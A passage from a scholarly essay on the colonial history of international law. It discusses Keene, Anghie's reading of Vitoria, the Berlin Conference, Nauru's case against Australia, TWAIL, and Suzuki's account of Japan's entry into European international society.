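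The Act does not follow Keene's scheme exactly. Craven points out that the Act distinguishes between occupying territory and assuming a protectorate. Occupation treated land as though it belonged to nobody. A protectorate usually rested on a treaty in which an African ruler gave up certain powers, so it presupposed that the ruler had them to give. The protectorate is a clear example of divisible sovereignty, but occupation is not, because it recognized no existing sovereignty that could be divided.

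Leopold's association was not among the fourteen governments. During the conference, one government after another recognized it in side agreements, two of which also set borders with France and Portugal. The association then adhered to the General Act, and later in 1885 it became the Congo Free State, under Leopold's personal rule.

The clause on consent did little to protect Zanzibar. During the conference, the German adventurer Carl Peters was collecting treaties on the East African mainland, some of them in areas the sultan claimed. The day after the powers signed the Act, the German emperor gave Peters's company a charter to govern them. The sultan protested, but gave way after a German naval squadron anchored off his palace in August 1885. The next year Britain and Germany agreed to limit his mainland territory to a coastal strip ten miles wide, and in 1890 Zanzibar became a British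 protectorate.

Historians disagree about how much the Act mattered. Craven quotes Sybil Crowe, an early historian of the conference, who called its rules on new claims empty. They applied only to the coasts, most of which Europeans had already claimed, and required notice only after the fact. Monopolies flourished in the Congo despite the promise of free trade. The German Federal Foreign Office, in *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, says that the conference drew no specific borders but provided a legal framework for dividing the continent. It also says that claimants now had to establish authority throughout their territory, but Article 35 of the treaty covers only occupied regions on the coasts. Craven argues that international control of the Congo was meant to prevent colonization but ended up bringing it about.

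Later complaints against Leopold support Keene's argument better than the Act's effect on the map does. As his agents' brutality became known, the British Foreign Office compiled a 265-page brief accusing him of violating the spirit of the Berlin Act. It objected that he had broken the rules for governing Africans, not that Europeans governed them. This suggests that the colonial pattern had its own standards and that governments could recognize a breach of them.

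Many Africans saw the agreement only as theft. According to African Arguments' *A robbery on so large a scale* (2024), the Lagos Observer wrote in the week before the General Act was signed that the world had "perhaps, never witnessed a robbery on so large a scale". The fourteen governments did not ask Africans to accept their rules, so the two sides did not form a society in Bull's sense. It may be more accurate to speak of one order with members and outsiders than of two orders. *Colonialism and Domination* (2012) describes a widely shared view that the European states-system and colonial expansion were closely connected. The General Act supports that view, because the signatories kept the peace among themselves partly by agreeing on how to take other people's land.

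### Poland: a member destroyed

Austria, Prussia and Russia used the same method on a European state. Poland was a Christian kingdom with ambassadors in the capitals of Europe, so toleration should have protected it. But in 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to prevent any reform of its constitution, under which a single deputy could block all legislation. In the first partition, in 1772, the three powers took nearly a third of its territory and then made its parliament ratify the loss while foreign troops were in Warsaw. After the last partition they agreed never to use the name of the Kingdom of Poland again.

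Keene could reply that the partitions broke the rule of toleration but do not disprove its existence. Contemporaries did see them as a breach. Edmund Burke called the partition of 1772 the first great breach in Europe's political system, and Austria and Prussia felt they needed to publish medieval claims to the land they took. By contrast, no government at Berlin in 1885 thought that taking African land broke any rule. This difference is some of the best evidence that Europeans applied different rules to members and outsiders.

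But Frederick II of Prussia also compared his new Polish subjects to the Iroquois and talked of civilizing them. He was applying the language of colonial rule to fellow Europeans in the 1770s, long before the lawyers had fixed a border between civilized and uncivilized nations. Being European apparently gave a people little protection from being ranked lower when other Europeans wanted its land.

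### Latin America: members under threat

Latin America does not fit neatly on either side of Keene's line. Its states were outside Europe, but European governments had recognized most of them as sovereign by the mid-nineteenth century. France nevertheless invaded Mexico in the 1860s and installed an Austrian archduke as emperor. British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela in 1902 to collect debts. Two years later President Theodore Roosevelt announced that chronic wrongdoing in the Americas might require intervention by "some civilized nation", and in 1905 American officials took over the customs houses of the Dominican Republic. The country was still a recognized state with its own government, but foreigners collected its main revenue, so its sovereignty was divided in the way Keene describes.

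No Latin American government attended the Berlin Conference, but their diplomats watched what followed. *Seeing the Berlin Conference from the Periphery* describes how Colombia's minister in Washington, Ricardo Becerra, visited his Mexican counterpart, Matías Romero, in September 1885 to discuss a clash between Germany and Spain elsewhere in the world. That month the two powers were disputing the Caroline Islands in the Pacific, which Spain claimed but had never administered. Latin American states also claimed large interiors where they had little or no presence, so they had reason to worry about any rule that made title to territory depend on occupation.

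The same article finds that these diplomats opposed intervention but accepted much of the thinking behind it, including the idea that some peoples were more civilized than others. Their governments also acted on that idea. On 1 January 1885, during the Berlin Conference, Sayhueque, one of the last Indigenous leaders resisting in Patagonia, surrendered to the Argentine army. Argentina expected foreign powers to respect its sovereignty while it conquered its southern frontier in the name of civilization. Suzuki later described Japan in similar terms.

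A scheme with only two positions cannot accommodate a state like Argentina, which was both vulnerable to stronger powers and a colonizer itself. Keene returned to the subject in a 2014 essay in the journal *Millennium* on the standard of civilization, the expansion thesis and, in the words of its title, the "Nineteenth-century International Social Space". A social space can have many positions, so the phrase suits Latin America better than the idea of a border between two orders. His work on Britain's treaties against the slave trade also suggests more than two positions, since Britain used different kinds of treaty for different kinds of ruler.

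### A single order with two purposes

Keene argues that the two patterns merged in the twentieth century, as European states gradually recognized non-European ones as equals and Europeans began to apply the idea of civilization to one another. The medal that Britain issued to its soldiers after the First World War bore the words "The Great War for Civilisation". Keene sees the struggle against Nazism as the high point of this change, because Europeans were now defending civilization against a version of the racism they had once used to decide who counted as civilized.

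After 1945 the same rules were supposed to apply to everyone, but they still served both purposes, toleration and civilization. The United Nations is supposed to respect the sovereign equality of its members, and Article 55 of its Charter also commits it to promoting economic progress and human rights. Keene sees the influence of the old civilizing purpose in development agencies, humanitarian law and pressure on governments to become democratic. Nineteenth-century lawyers had avoided a conflict between the two purposes by applying toleration to some peoples and civilization to others. Their successors stopped dividing peoples this way but kept both purposes, and Keene thinks this is why sovereignty and human rights now conflict. He admits that he has no clear solution.

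English School writers can explain the same conflict without reference to empire, as the old disagreement between pluralists and solidarists over the rights of individuals. Keene adds that solidarist ideas have a colonial past, which helps explain why many governments in Asia and Africa distrust them. This does not show that the ideas still serve colonial purposes. In the second half of the twentieth century, newly independent states were among the strongest advocates of outside pressure on South Africa over apartheid, which its government insisted was a domestic matter. In 1977, after years of African and Asian campaigning, the Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa, the first on any UN member.

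## Was international law formed through colonial conquest?

Keene largely kept the English School's description of toleration among Europeans, but Antony Anghie departs from it in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005). He argues that lawyers developed many of the basic doctrines of international law, above all sovereignty, while trying to account for relations between Europeans and the peoples they were colonizing. The expansion account instead depends on the main doctrines having come out of dealings among European states before lawyers applied them elsewhere.

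Anghie finds this opposite order in most histories of the law, including some by critics of empire. The Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui, for example, wrote that the European system did not change fundamentally when it reached other continents. Textbooks usually begin by asking how there can be law among sovereign states with no ruler above them. Anghie thinks this question belongs to European history and hides the earlier question of how some peoples came to count as sovereign while others did not.

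Antony Anghie sees a pattern he calls the "dynamic of difference." Lawyers describe one culture as universal and civilized and another as particular and uncivilized, then devise techniques for closing the gap. The gap never closes, because each step toward the civilized standard reveals some further difference.

Few scholars now deny that international law helped to justify colonial rule. Anghie goes further, claiming that sovereignty itself took shape in the colonial encounter and that the same pattern has recurred in every period since, including in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

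### Vitoria's lecture

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar, taught theology at the University of Salamanca from 1526 until he died in 1546. In January 1539 he gave a public lecture on Spain's right to rule the Americas. Scholars usually call it *De Indis*, though its English translation is headed *The First Relectio*. He said that reports of massacres, plundered innocents and deposed princes gave good reason to doubt that right.

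Vitoria then rejected seven of the usual grounds for Spanish rule. He argued that the emperor was not lord of the world and that the pope had no civil power over unbelievers. Refusing Christianity did not justify war, because belief is an act of will and an army could only make the Indians pretend to believe. Their sins did not justify conquest either, since on that principle kingdoms in Europe would change hands daily. Some Indians had accepted the king of Spain as their lord, but Vitoria discounted their consent because they were afraid and may not have understood what the armed men wanted.

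Having disposed of the pope and the emperor, he needed some other law that covered both sides. Anghie's reading follows how he found one:

1. The Indians have reason. Vitoria pointed to their orderly political communities, marriages, magistrates, laws, workshops and system of exchange. They were therefore true owners of their land, publicly and privately, "just like Christians".
2. A universal law binds everyone who has reason. This is the *jus gentium*, or law of nations, which Vitoria defined as what natural reason has established among all nations.
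3. Under that law, Spaniards may travel to the Indians' lands, live there, trade and preach, provided they do no harm. Vitoria gave fourteen proofs of the right to travel, including a line of Virgil and the point that France could not lawfully keep out harmless Spaniards. Indian princes could not stop their subjects from selling gold and silver to them.
4. Indians who block these rights, after the Spaniards have tried persuasion, do them a wrong.
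5. A wrong received is the one just cause of war. If the Indians persist in trying to destroy the Spaniards, the Spaniards may take their goods, make captives of them, depose their lords and appoint new ones.

Vitoria thus denied that Spain could take the Indians' land on the ground that they were irrational heathens, but held that it could do so if they broke a law that bound them as rational people. ICT, a Native American news organisation, makes the same point about religion, saying that the Indians did not lose their rights by being heathens but could lose them by keeping out missionaries. It quotes Anghie's description of war as the means "by which Indians and their territory are converted into Spaniards and Spanish territory".

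On paper, Vitoria's rules applied equally to both sides, since neither Indian nor Spanish princes could forbid trade between their peoples. But in 1539 no one from Mexico or Peru was sailing to Spain to trade, so only the Spanish had any use for a right to cross the ocean. The Spanish also decided for themselves whether the Indians had wronged them.

### Did Vitoria justify the conquest?

Anghie also says that Vitoria characterized the Indians as primitive and therefore lacking full legal personality. The lecture only partly supports this reading. Vitoria attributed what he saw as the Indians' stupidity to a bad upbringing, and added that many Spanish peasants differed little from brutes. But near the end he raised the argument that Spain might govern the Indians for their own good because they were unfit to run a proper state. He neither affirmed nor entirely condemned this argument, and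 insisted that any such rule must be for the Indians' benefit and not merely for Spanish profit.

His companion lecture on the law of war contains a plainer double standard. In wars against Muslims, he said, it was lawful to enslave even innocent women and children. In wars between Christians it was lawful only to hold them for ransom, because Christians had a rule against enslaving one another. This restraint clearly protected members and not outsiders, though the outsiders here were Muslims rather than Indians.

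Vitoria's defenders stress the limits he placed on war. He said that the Indians could be excused for fearing armed strangers, and that if they attacked out of fear, the Spaniards could defend themselves but not plunder them or seize their cities. Mantilla (2021), in *Francisco de Vitoria's Normative Ideas and the Beginnings of International Law*, points to a letter of 1534 in which Vitoria condemned the conquest of the Inca empire and the massacre at Cajamarca, where Francisco Pizarro's men had captured the Inca ruler two years earlier. Mantilla contrasts him with Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who thought the Indians naturally inferior and their interests irrelevant. The emperor Charles V did not welcome Vitoria's lecture, and in November 1539 he ordered the head of Vitoria's convent to stop the friars from discussing Spain's title to the Indies.

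Anghie accepts that Vitoria was a brave champion of the Indians in his time, but calls the work an insidious justification of conquest because it uses the language of liberality and equality. Both sides can be right, because a theologian who meant to restrain conquerors could still have written an argument that later ones found useful. To show that they did use it, a historian has to look at later readers. *Defending Empire* includes one, the English lawyer Travers Twiss, who in 1856 praised Vitoria and a fellow friar for vindicating "the right of the oppressed". Twiss later took a salary to defend Leopold II's occupation of the Congo.

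### The quarrel over context

The Australian historian Ian Hunter thinks Anghie should not judge Vitoria at all. According to Wheatley's *Genealogy of a Battlefront* (2022), Hunter argues that Anghie measures sixteenth-century ideas against a standard of global justice that nobody had at the time. In his view, calling Vitoria's law unfairly European assumes that a truly universal law was available to him. Hunter adds that the idea of universal justice is a product of European universities, which makes the postcolonial critics Eurocentric themselves.

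Koskenniemi (2014), in *Vitoria and Us*, doubts that Anghie assumed any such standard. He reads Anghie as showing that the belief in a universal natural law had erased the Indians' own view of the world. This is a fair reply, because one can show that a rule favoured the people who wrote it without claiming to have a perfect rule to replace it.

Hunter also argues that lawyers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries used natural law mainly to build states and conduct diplomacy within Europe. This historical claim is harder for Anghie to answer because his book moves from Vitoria to the late nineteenth century, with little on the period between.

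Orford (2012), in *The Past as Law or History?*, defends Anghie by arguing that lawyers use the past differently from historians. Historians influenced by Quentin Skinner, the Cambridge scholar of political thought, try to recover what a text meant to its author and first readers, while judges and advocates read old texts to find out what people owe one another now. In later essays, Orford argues that anachronism has a legitimate role in legal method.

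She also argues that Anghie's critics have overlooked the context he chose. Anghie opens with James Brown Scott, a founder of the American Society of International Law, who had the Carnegie foundations publish translations of the "classics" of the field, including Vitoria's lectures in 1917. In a 1934 book, Scott presented Vitoria as the founder of international law. He praised Vitoria's views on free trade and navigation, and found the principle behind the League of Nations mandates in the passage on governing the Indians for their own good. Vitoria had declined to affirm that passage, but Scott called the principle praiseworthy and wrote of helping "the laggards in the march of civilization". An artist painting the great lawgivers for the US Department of Justice could find no portrait of Vitoria, so he used Scott's head and hands.

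Orford's reply is persuasive about the twentieth century, but it weakens Anghie's argument. If the Vitoria who matters is the one Scott put together, Anghie has shown how Americans justified a new kind of empire, but not that the conquest of the Americas formed international law. Armitage (2022), in *Home and the World*, describes how historians used to arrange Vitoria, Grotius and others in a line leading to the modern discipline. Koskenniemi has called the standard histories a myth and dates the profession from 1873, when a group of lawyers founded the Institut de droit international.

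The dispute is partly political. Orford and Koskenniemi fear that historians who confine each text to its own time will make it harder to criticize empire's effects today. Koskenniemi wrote that the validity of critical histories lies in what they contribute to emancipation, rather than in their correspondence with facts. The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice asked who is to judge which causes are emancipatory, since reactionary movements have always had their own versions of history. Fitzmaurice has the better argument, and Wheatley explains why the critics would lose little by accepting it. Empire's effects are visible in the present, so the critics can study them without treating five centuries as a single context.

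### Sovereignty as a circle

By the late nineteenth century most international lawyers were positivists, who held that law comes from the will and practice of states, not from nature or God. Anghie thinks they recreated Vitoria's gap between civilized and uncivilized peoples in a new vocabulary of consent and recognition, although they believed they had broken with his kind of argument.

Positivists also faced an objection within Europe. The English philosopher John Austin had argued that law is the command of a sovereign, so rules among sovereigns are not really law. Positivists could answer that states formed a society whose members had accepted its rules, but they then had to say who belonged to it.

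If sovereignty had required only governing a territory and answering to no one, the rulers of China, Siam and Asante would have qualified. Lawyers therefore added that a sovereign state must also belong to the society of civilized nations, which consisted of sovereign states that recognized one another. A positivist could then say that Asante was not sovereign because it was not a member, and that it was not a member because the members had not recognized it as a civilized state.

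Anghie found the lawyers' definitions of civilization, sovereignty and international society circular, according to *Is Another World Possible?* (2026), an essay by a University of Auckland legal scholar in the *American Journal of International Law* that compares Anghie's book with two later ones. He also found that the techniques the lawyers built on these definitions contradicted one another. Treaties are the clearest example. European governments cited treaties with African rulers to prove their claims to one another, yet the doctrine of occupation assumed that such rulers had no sovereignty to sign away. John Westlake, who taught international law at Cambridge, tried to resolve this contradiction in 1894 by saying that such rulers could transfer property but not sovereignty, which they did not have.

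The test of civilization is Anghie's best evidence that the colonial encounter shaped the doctrine of sovereignty. Lawyers needed the test to explain why a treaty with France bound Britain in a way that a treaty with Asante did not, but they did not need it to settle a dispute between France and Prussia. Governments also argued over recognition in cases that had nothing to do with civilization, such as Spain's rebellious American colonies in the 1820s and Belgium in the 1830s, after it had broken away from the Netherlands. The colonial encounter therefore accounts for only part of the doctrine.

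Anghie's explanation of why the gap never closed is also rather abstract. Tzouvala (2020), in *The Standard of Civilisation in the Nineteenth Century*, links the gap's persistence to capitalism. The lawyers insisted that capitalist modernity was the only path to equal rights, which she calls the "logic of improvement". They also wrote about non-Europeans in racial and infantilizing terms, the "logic of biology", which implied that some peoples might never gain those rights.

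### The Ottoman Empire and the dissenters

The political theorist Jennifer Pitts offers a more varied picture in *Boundaries of the International* (2018). She writes in the same critical tradition as Anghie but concentrates on the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so she covers much of the period that Anghie passes over.

Pitts's main case is the Ottoman Empire, which ruled much of south-eastern Europe and had made treaties with Christian states for centuries. Eighteenth-century Europeans commonly described the Ottomans as alien despots outside the European legal community. But Vattel included Muslim states in the family of nations, while depicting them as untrustworthy aggressors. The German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens routinely treated the empire as a European power. An English ambassador to Constantinople reported that the Ottoman government was bound by law and less despotic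 than some Christian ones. Ottoman leaders also appealed to the law of nations. Pitts concludes that their state had long been part of Europe's emerging legal order.

This evidence counts against Bull's view that no international society before the nineteenth century included both European and Asian states. Bull's defenders could reply that European writers still disagreed about whether the Ottomans belonged. But in 1750 the question was at least open, and by 1856 European governments thought it was theirs to settle. The treatment of the capitulations changed in the same way. Sultans had granted them in the sixteenth century as favours to foreign merchants, but by the nineteenth century European governments treated them as rights the sultan could not revoke.

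Pitts also found Europeans who rejected the prevailing view of non-European peoples:

- Edmund Burke, who prosecuted the East India Company's governor Warren Hastings in Parliament, insisted that Indian princes had standing under the law of nations.
- The British judge William Scott, who decided disputes over captured ships, thought courts should apply that law to non-European states with some indulgence.
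- Jeremy Bentham argued that world peace required all states to free their colonies, though he later held only that European states should stay out of one another's.
- Francis Newman argued that Britain owed treaty obligations to Indian principalities as independent states. He wrote in the years around 1864, when Henry Maine was advising the viceroy that sovereignty was divisible.

Others tried to use international law to defend themselves. After the French invaded Algiers, an Algerian businessman and scholar compiled passages from Vattel in translation to oppose them, and the Chinese commissioner at Canton did the same against the British.

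The dissenters make it harder to believe that the same structure repeated itself from Vitoria onward. Eighteenth-century lawyers included some non-European states, with reservations, and their nineteenth-century successors excluded those states. If the law had been fundamentally exclusionary from the start, the later lawyers would not have needed to narrow it. But the dissenters lost, and the Auckland reviewer concludes that European international law did not always side with empire, though its overall direction tended to follow the interests of powerful states.

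### The mandates

Anghie argues that lawyers first tried to close the gap between peoples deemed civilized and uncivilized through administration under the League of Nations mandates. The victors of the First World War sorted the territories they had taken from Germany and the Ottomans into three classes by how close each supposedly was to self-government. Class A, which included Iraq and Syria, needed only "advice and assistance" for a time. Class B covered most of Germany's former colonies in central and eastern Africa. Class C, which included South West Africa and the Pacific islands, could be governed as part of the mandatory power's own territory.

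Vitoria and the positivists had asked whether a people had sovereignty. League lawyers assumed that sovereignty came in degrees, and that every society could be ranked by how closely it resembled a European nation-state. Mandatory powers reported each year to a commission in Geneva, which collected information on labour, health, land and trade. Anghie argues that this gave an international institution access to the interior of a society for the first time, and that the World Bank and the IMF inherited its methods. A government might gain formal independence and still have outsiders judging how it ran its economy.

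The reviewer thinks he overstated how unusual the mandate system was. The International Labour Organization used similar statistical and administrative methods in sovereign states during the same years. If officials also applied these methods to Europeans, the methods cannot have been purely a means of managing colonial difference. The peoples under mandate were studied through the system, but they also used it to attack the mandatory powers' claim to rule them.

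### Nauru's phosphate

Anghie's work on this history began with Nauru, a Pacific island of about eight square miles with large deposits of phosphate, a raw material for fertilizer. Germany had annexed it in 1888, and a company had been shipping phosphate from it since 1907. Australian forces took the island in 1914. In 1919 Australia, Britain and New Zealand agreed to run the phosphate industry jointly and sell the phosphate to their own farmers at cost. The following year the League gave Britain a Class C mandate over the island. The three governments held the mandate together, and Australia administered the island.

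The people of Nauru opposed the mining, which left jagged pillars of coral where nothing could be farmed. After the Second World War the island became a United Nations trust territory under the same three governments. In 1964 the islanders turned down an Australian plan to resettle them on an island off Queensland. They became independent in 1968, after agreeing to buy the phosphate works, and still held the former administrators responsible for the land already ruined.

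In 1986 Nauru set up a commission of inquiry under the Sri Lankan jurist Christopher Weeramantry, who employed Anghie as a research assistant. Anghie was disturbed to find that international law had legitimized colonial exploitation and also seemed to have developed many ways of preventing claims for reparation. He worked backward to the mandates, then to the nineteenth-century ideas of statehood behind the arguments against compensation, and then to Vitoria. This order of research may explain why he found so much continuity. A scholar who traces a dispute back to its sources naturally notices the ideas that led to it more than those that lawyers dropped.

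Nauru sued Australia in the International Court of Justice in May 1989. Australia argued, among other things, that the UN had ended the trusteeship without reserving any claims and that the court could not judge Australia without also judging Britain and New Zealand, which were not parties. In June 1992 the judges rejected these objections and by nine votes to four allowed the main claim to proceed. In August 1993, before the court ruled on that claim, Australia agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars, 57 million by the end of August 1994 and the other 50 million over twenty years, while maintaining that it was not responsible for restoring the land. Nauru dropped the case that September. Britain and New Zealand later contributed 12 million each.

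The outcome does not fit Anghie's darkest suggestion, because a former dependency got money from a colonial administrator by going to court. But its claim rested largely on the duties Australia accepted as a trustee. Most former colonies were never trust territories and could not point to a similar promise. Because the parties settled, the court never ruled on whether a state must pay for colonial exploitation as such.

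### Reformers and doubters

Legal scholars took up these questions in a movement called Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL). Gathii (2011), in *TWAIL*, traces its present form to the late 1990s and says its members have never sought a single authoritative voice. They see themselves as heirs to the lawyers of the decolonization period. Anghie and the Indian scholar B. S. Chimni named that earlier generation TWAIL I and their own TWAIL II, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *TWAIL Coordinates* (2019).

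The older generation wanted to reform the law and believed they could. Some, such as the Nigerian jurist T. O. Elias, looked for principles of treaty-making and equity in African and Asian traditions, to show that Europeans had not invented them. Others tried to remove specific colonial rules, such as those that protected foreign companies against nationalization. The Indian jurist R. P. Anand described international law as "a perpetual becoming", which new states could help remake.

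TWAIL II scholars are less confident. *What Is TWAIL?* (Mutua, 2000) uses the strongest language, calling the regime of international law illegitimate and describing it as a predatory system that sustains the West's plunder of the Third World. Mutua still wants to keep international law, but he wants scholars to purge it of its racial and hegemonic biases and make it truly universal. Chimni, who published a manifesto for the movement in the 2000s, called for practical measures such as making international institutions and multinational companies more accountable and using the language of human rights effectively.

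Anghie has less reason than either to expect success, since an endless dynamic would absorb each reform in turn. He finds it inside the new states too, whose governments set out to civilize their own minorities. That observation widens his theory but weakens it, because European governments were also forcibly assimilating their own minorities. If every state-builder does this, the pattern may owe as much to the modern state as to colonialism. Anghie leaves open whether a non-imperial international law is possible. He concludes that the Third World cannot abandon the law, because it plays too large a part in how people interpret world events. Jens Bartelson, whose *Becoming International* is the third book in the review essay, would rather see the whole international order end.

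In a 2023 retrospective on Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) in the *European Journal of International Law*, Anghie argued that the distinction between First and Third Worlds still matters in the law on the use of force, migration and human rights. Kapur (2023), in *TWAIL and Alternative Visions*, replied by looking for TWAIL's redemptive potential in human rights. Becker Lorca (2023) thought TWAIL had become one of the dominant approaches to international law and now "civilizes" it by making its colonial origins harder to ignore.

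Influence among scholars does not guarantee influence over governments. In *Let Us All Agree to Die a Little*, Modirzadeh (2023) calls TWAIL's promise of radical change unfulfilled. Her title comes from a 1963 speech in which Ahmed Ben Bella, prime minister of newly independent Algeria, asked other African leaders to share the sacrifices needed to free the rest of the continent.

### Do origins settle what a law is now?

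The American lawyer Brad Roth, whom Orford quotes, calls colonialism "a legal aberration" and thinks that describing today's law as continuous with Western domination belittles what anticolonial movements achieved. His objection has force, because a rule's origin does not determine its use. South Africa received South West Africa as a Class C mandate and later refused to give it up. Lawyers had written the phrase "sacred trust" to describe colonial administration, but in 1971 the International Court of Justice held that the trust's purpose had been the self-determination of the people concerned and that South Africa's presence was illegal. The judges used the phrase to help end South African rule, and the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

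Origins still matter when a current rule depends on the old distinction. Companies that had obtained concessions from colonial governments expected independent ones to honour them, and in the decades after the Second World War arbitrators developed a new international law of contracts that helped to protect them. Third World governments tried to change this through the New International Economic Order, their 1970s programme for a fairer world economy. Anghie's history is useful on such questions because it helps lawyers identify which rules to examine. They then have to establish whether a particular rule still disadvantages former colonies by studying how it operates today.

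The 2026 review essay also raises a difficulty for Anghie that he could not have foreseen in 2005. The empires he describes wanted to teach and reform the people they ruled, and their lawyers worked to justify this. The reviewer sees the return of a more brutal imperialism that sets out to destroy or remove civilian populations, sometimes without appealing to international law. Nauru could at least hold Australia to the promises Australia had made when it took charge of the island, but a people whose conqueror makes no promises cannot do this.

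## What did Japan and China learn when they entered?

Keene and Anghie worked mainly from European writings. Shogo Suzuki (2005), in *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*, used Chinese and Japanese sources to ask why two neighbours that had seldom fought each other went to war in 1894, a few decades after European and American gunboats had forced both open. He thinks the war was partly a result of what Japan had learned from the Western powers.

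Socialization means learning a group's rules by joining it. English School scholars of East Asia, chiefly Gerrit Gong and Hidemi Suganami, saw evidence of this when China and Japan adopted international law, opened embassies and rebuilt their courts. Gong concluded that China entered international society in the 1940s, while Yongjin Zhang put the date in the late 1920s. Suzuki objects that this approach looks only at outcomes and assumes that older members pass on one set of rules, made for order and coexistence, which a newcomer either absorbs or does not.

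Gong and Suganami did notice that Japan had also learned from how the West treated it. Suganami wrote that Japan's dealings with Korea and China resembled the West's earlier dealings with Japan. Gong saw that when Japan imposed an unequal treaty on Korea, it copied the ones imposed on Japan, and he attributed this partly to selfishness. Suzuki asks why the selfishness took this form, and why it did so only after Japan had met the Europeans.

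He gives two reasons why the school did not pursue the question. Its founders wanted to know whether states without a common culture could form a society, so they needed to explain the spread of law and diplomacy. They also hoped to show that order was possible without a world government, so they tended to see the society's rules as benefiting whoever received them. In the journal article *Japan's socialization into janus-faced European International Society*, Suzuki (2005) argues that this commitment to order, together with the neglect of non-European views, threatens the school's claim to explain states' actions through the meanings states attach to them.

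### Two modes of conduct

Suzuki's alternative builds on Keene's work. Suzuki calls European international society "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces, because its members treated "civilized" states one way and everyone else another. States entering this society encountered both kinds of treatment and could learn both.

He adds to Keene's contrast between toleration and civilization an idea from the political scientist Christian Reus-Smit, who argues that every society of states rests on a shared belief about what states are for. Among Europeans, a state existed to help individuals pursue their own purposes and develop their abilities. Equal states made law by agreement, through treaties and multilateral conferences. Toward non-Europeans, a state's purpose was to spread good government and economic progress. The rules there rested on natural law, so they could bind a people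 that had never agreed to them. The typical institutions were the American federal union and Britain's paramountcy, or final say, over India's princes, both of which Keene had identified.

Bull's five institutions also worked differently outside Europe. European powers used war to crush resistance, often without legal limits. The great powers claimed a right to lead the work of civilizing. They kept a balance of power by dividing land and trade into spheres of influence to avoid fighting one another over them. Diplomats and lawyers provided the legal titles to territory. Lord Lugard, who worked for a British company in East Africa, admitted that its treaty with a Kikuyu chief was "an utter fraud" that no one who understood it would sign.

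Suzuki says that these are ideal types and that real events will not always fit them. The column for non-Europeans fits East Asia worst. No European power was paramount over China or Japan, and neither country joined a federation. Westerners coerced them through unequal treaties, which were binding because the two states had signed them, not because natural law required obedience. Suzuki's broader contrast between respect for members and tutelage for outsiders fits the region better than his list of institutions does.

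### What officials thought the rules were

At first, many Chinese and Japanese officials saw only the violence. Wei Yuan, a Chinese scholar whose geography of the maritime world appeared in 1844, believed that Europe had once been a single empire and that English and French greed for trade had broken it up. His book had reached Japan by 1851. Writers in both countries compared Europe to the Warring States, the period of Chinese history when rival kingdoms fought until one conquered the rest.

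As officials travelled and read more, some saw that Europeans followed different rules at home. Wang Tao, a Chinese journalist who had lived in Britain, wrote that the balance among four great powers had allowed Turkey to survive. Guo Songtao, China's first resident minister in London, was impressed by how much weight European states gave to good faith. Xue Fucheng, a later minister in Europe, noted in 1891 that Western diplomats were courteous to one another there and overbearing in China. He thought China was partly to blame, because earlier officials had told foreigners that Chinese customs were different and that they did not care about international law, and the foreigners had believed them.

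Japanese leaders made similar observations. In 1868 Kido Takayoshi, a founder of the Meiji government that took power that year, wrote in his diary that international law was a tool for depriving weak nations of their rights. In 1873 Bismarck told a visiting Japanese delegation that great powers appealed to the law when it suited them and turned to their armies when it did not. Fukuzawa Yukichi, the most widely read Japanese author on the West, argued that the balance of power protected small states in Europe but not in Asia, because Europeans sympathized with their own kind and would not step in to stop another Westerner in the East.

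Suzuki uses this evidence against Gong, who thought the Japanese had taken the standard of civilization too naively and had concluded that force decided everything only in 1895, when Russia, Germany and France made Japan return territory it had just won from China. Kido had been just as cynical in 1868. But his remark and Bismarck's show only that they thought power mattered, a view that a believer in plain power politics would share. Xue and Fukuzawa support Suzuki's argument better, because they saw that the same governments followed different rules depending on whom they were dealing with.

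### Japan rebuilds its state

If the rules differed in this way, a threatened government could arm itself or try to be treated as civilized, and Japan did both. In 1871 the Meiji government abolished the feudal domains and sent many of its leaders on a mission to America and Europe, led by Iwakura Tomomi, to study Western institutions and sound out foreign governments about revising the unequal treaties. The ministers who stayed behind introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a new land tax. In 1872 Tokyo banned tattooing and mixed bathing, which officials feared foreigners would find barbarous. A French jurist drafted a penal code that came into force in 1882, and the constitution of 1889 followed Prussian models.

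Suzuki distinguishes three levels of learning. In adaptation, a government temporarily changes its behaviour but not its aims. In strategic learning, it uses the new rules in dealing with others and makes limited reforms. In emulative learning, it changes its idea of what kind of state it is, and its interests change accordingly. He places Japan in the last group, and an 1887 memorandum by the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, fits that classification well. Inoue wrote that Asia and Africa had become the West's hunting ground and that Japan should respond by making itself a European-style empire on the edge of Asia. As a step towards this, he was prepared to seat foreign judges in Japanese courts if the powers would give up their consular courts, but the outcry in Japan that year forced him to resign.

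### Taiwan, Ryukyu and Korea

Suzuki argues that a civilized state also had to show that it could civilize others, and he reads Japan's early expansion partly as a demonstration of this, beginning in Taiwan. In 1871 villagers in the south of the island had killed 54 shipwrecked sailors from the Ryukyu Islands. When Japan complained, Chinese officials replied that the villagers lived beyond the reach of Chinese government. Charles LeGendre, an American adviser to the Japanese foreign ministry, argued that their land therefore belonged to nobody and was open to occupation. In 1874 Japan sent about 3,600 men to punish the "savages". About a dozen died in the fighting and more than 500 died of disease. China paid 500,000 taels of silver to get the troops out, and accepted that Japan had acted to protect its own subjects.

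That wording helped Japan with the Ryukyu kingdom, which had paid tribute to China for centuries and had also been under the control of the Japanese domain of Satsuma since 1609. European law did not allow for a country with two overlords. Japan ordered the king to stop sending tribute in 1875, and in 1879 it sent soldiers and police to depose him and made the islands a prefecture, Okinawa. The next year it offered China the southernmost islands in return for the trading privileges that Westerners had in China. The two sides drafted an agreement that China never signed. The offer is hard to reconcile with any purely idealistic reading, since Japan was willing to trade away people it had just claimed as its own to join the West in exploiting China.

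Japan did to Korea what the United States had done to Japan in the 1850s. After a Japanese warship exchanged fire with Korean shore batteries in 1875, Japanese envoys arrived with a naval force and obtained a treaty. Its first article declared Korea an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan. A later article let Japanese consuls try Japanese subjects accused of crimes in Korean ports, but Koreans in Japan received no such privilege. The declaration of equality was useful to Japan because it denied that Korea had any obligations to China.

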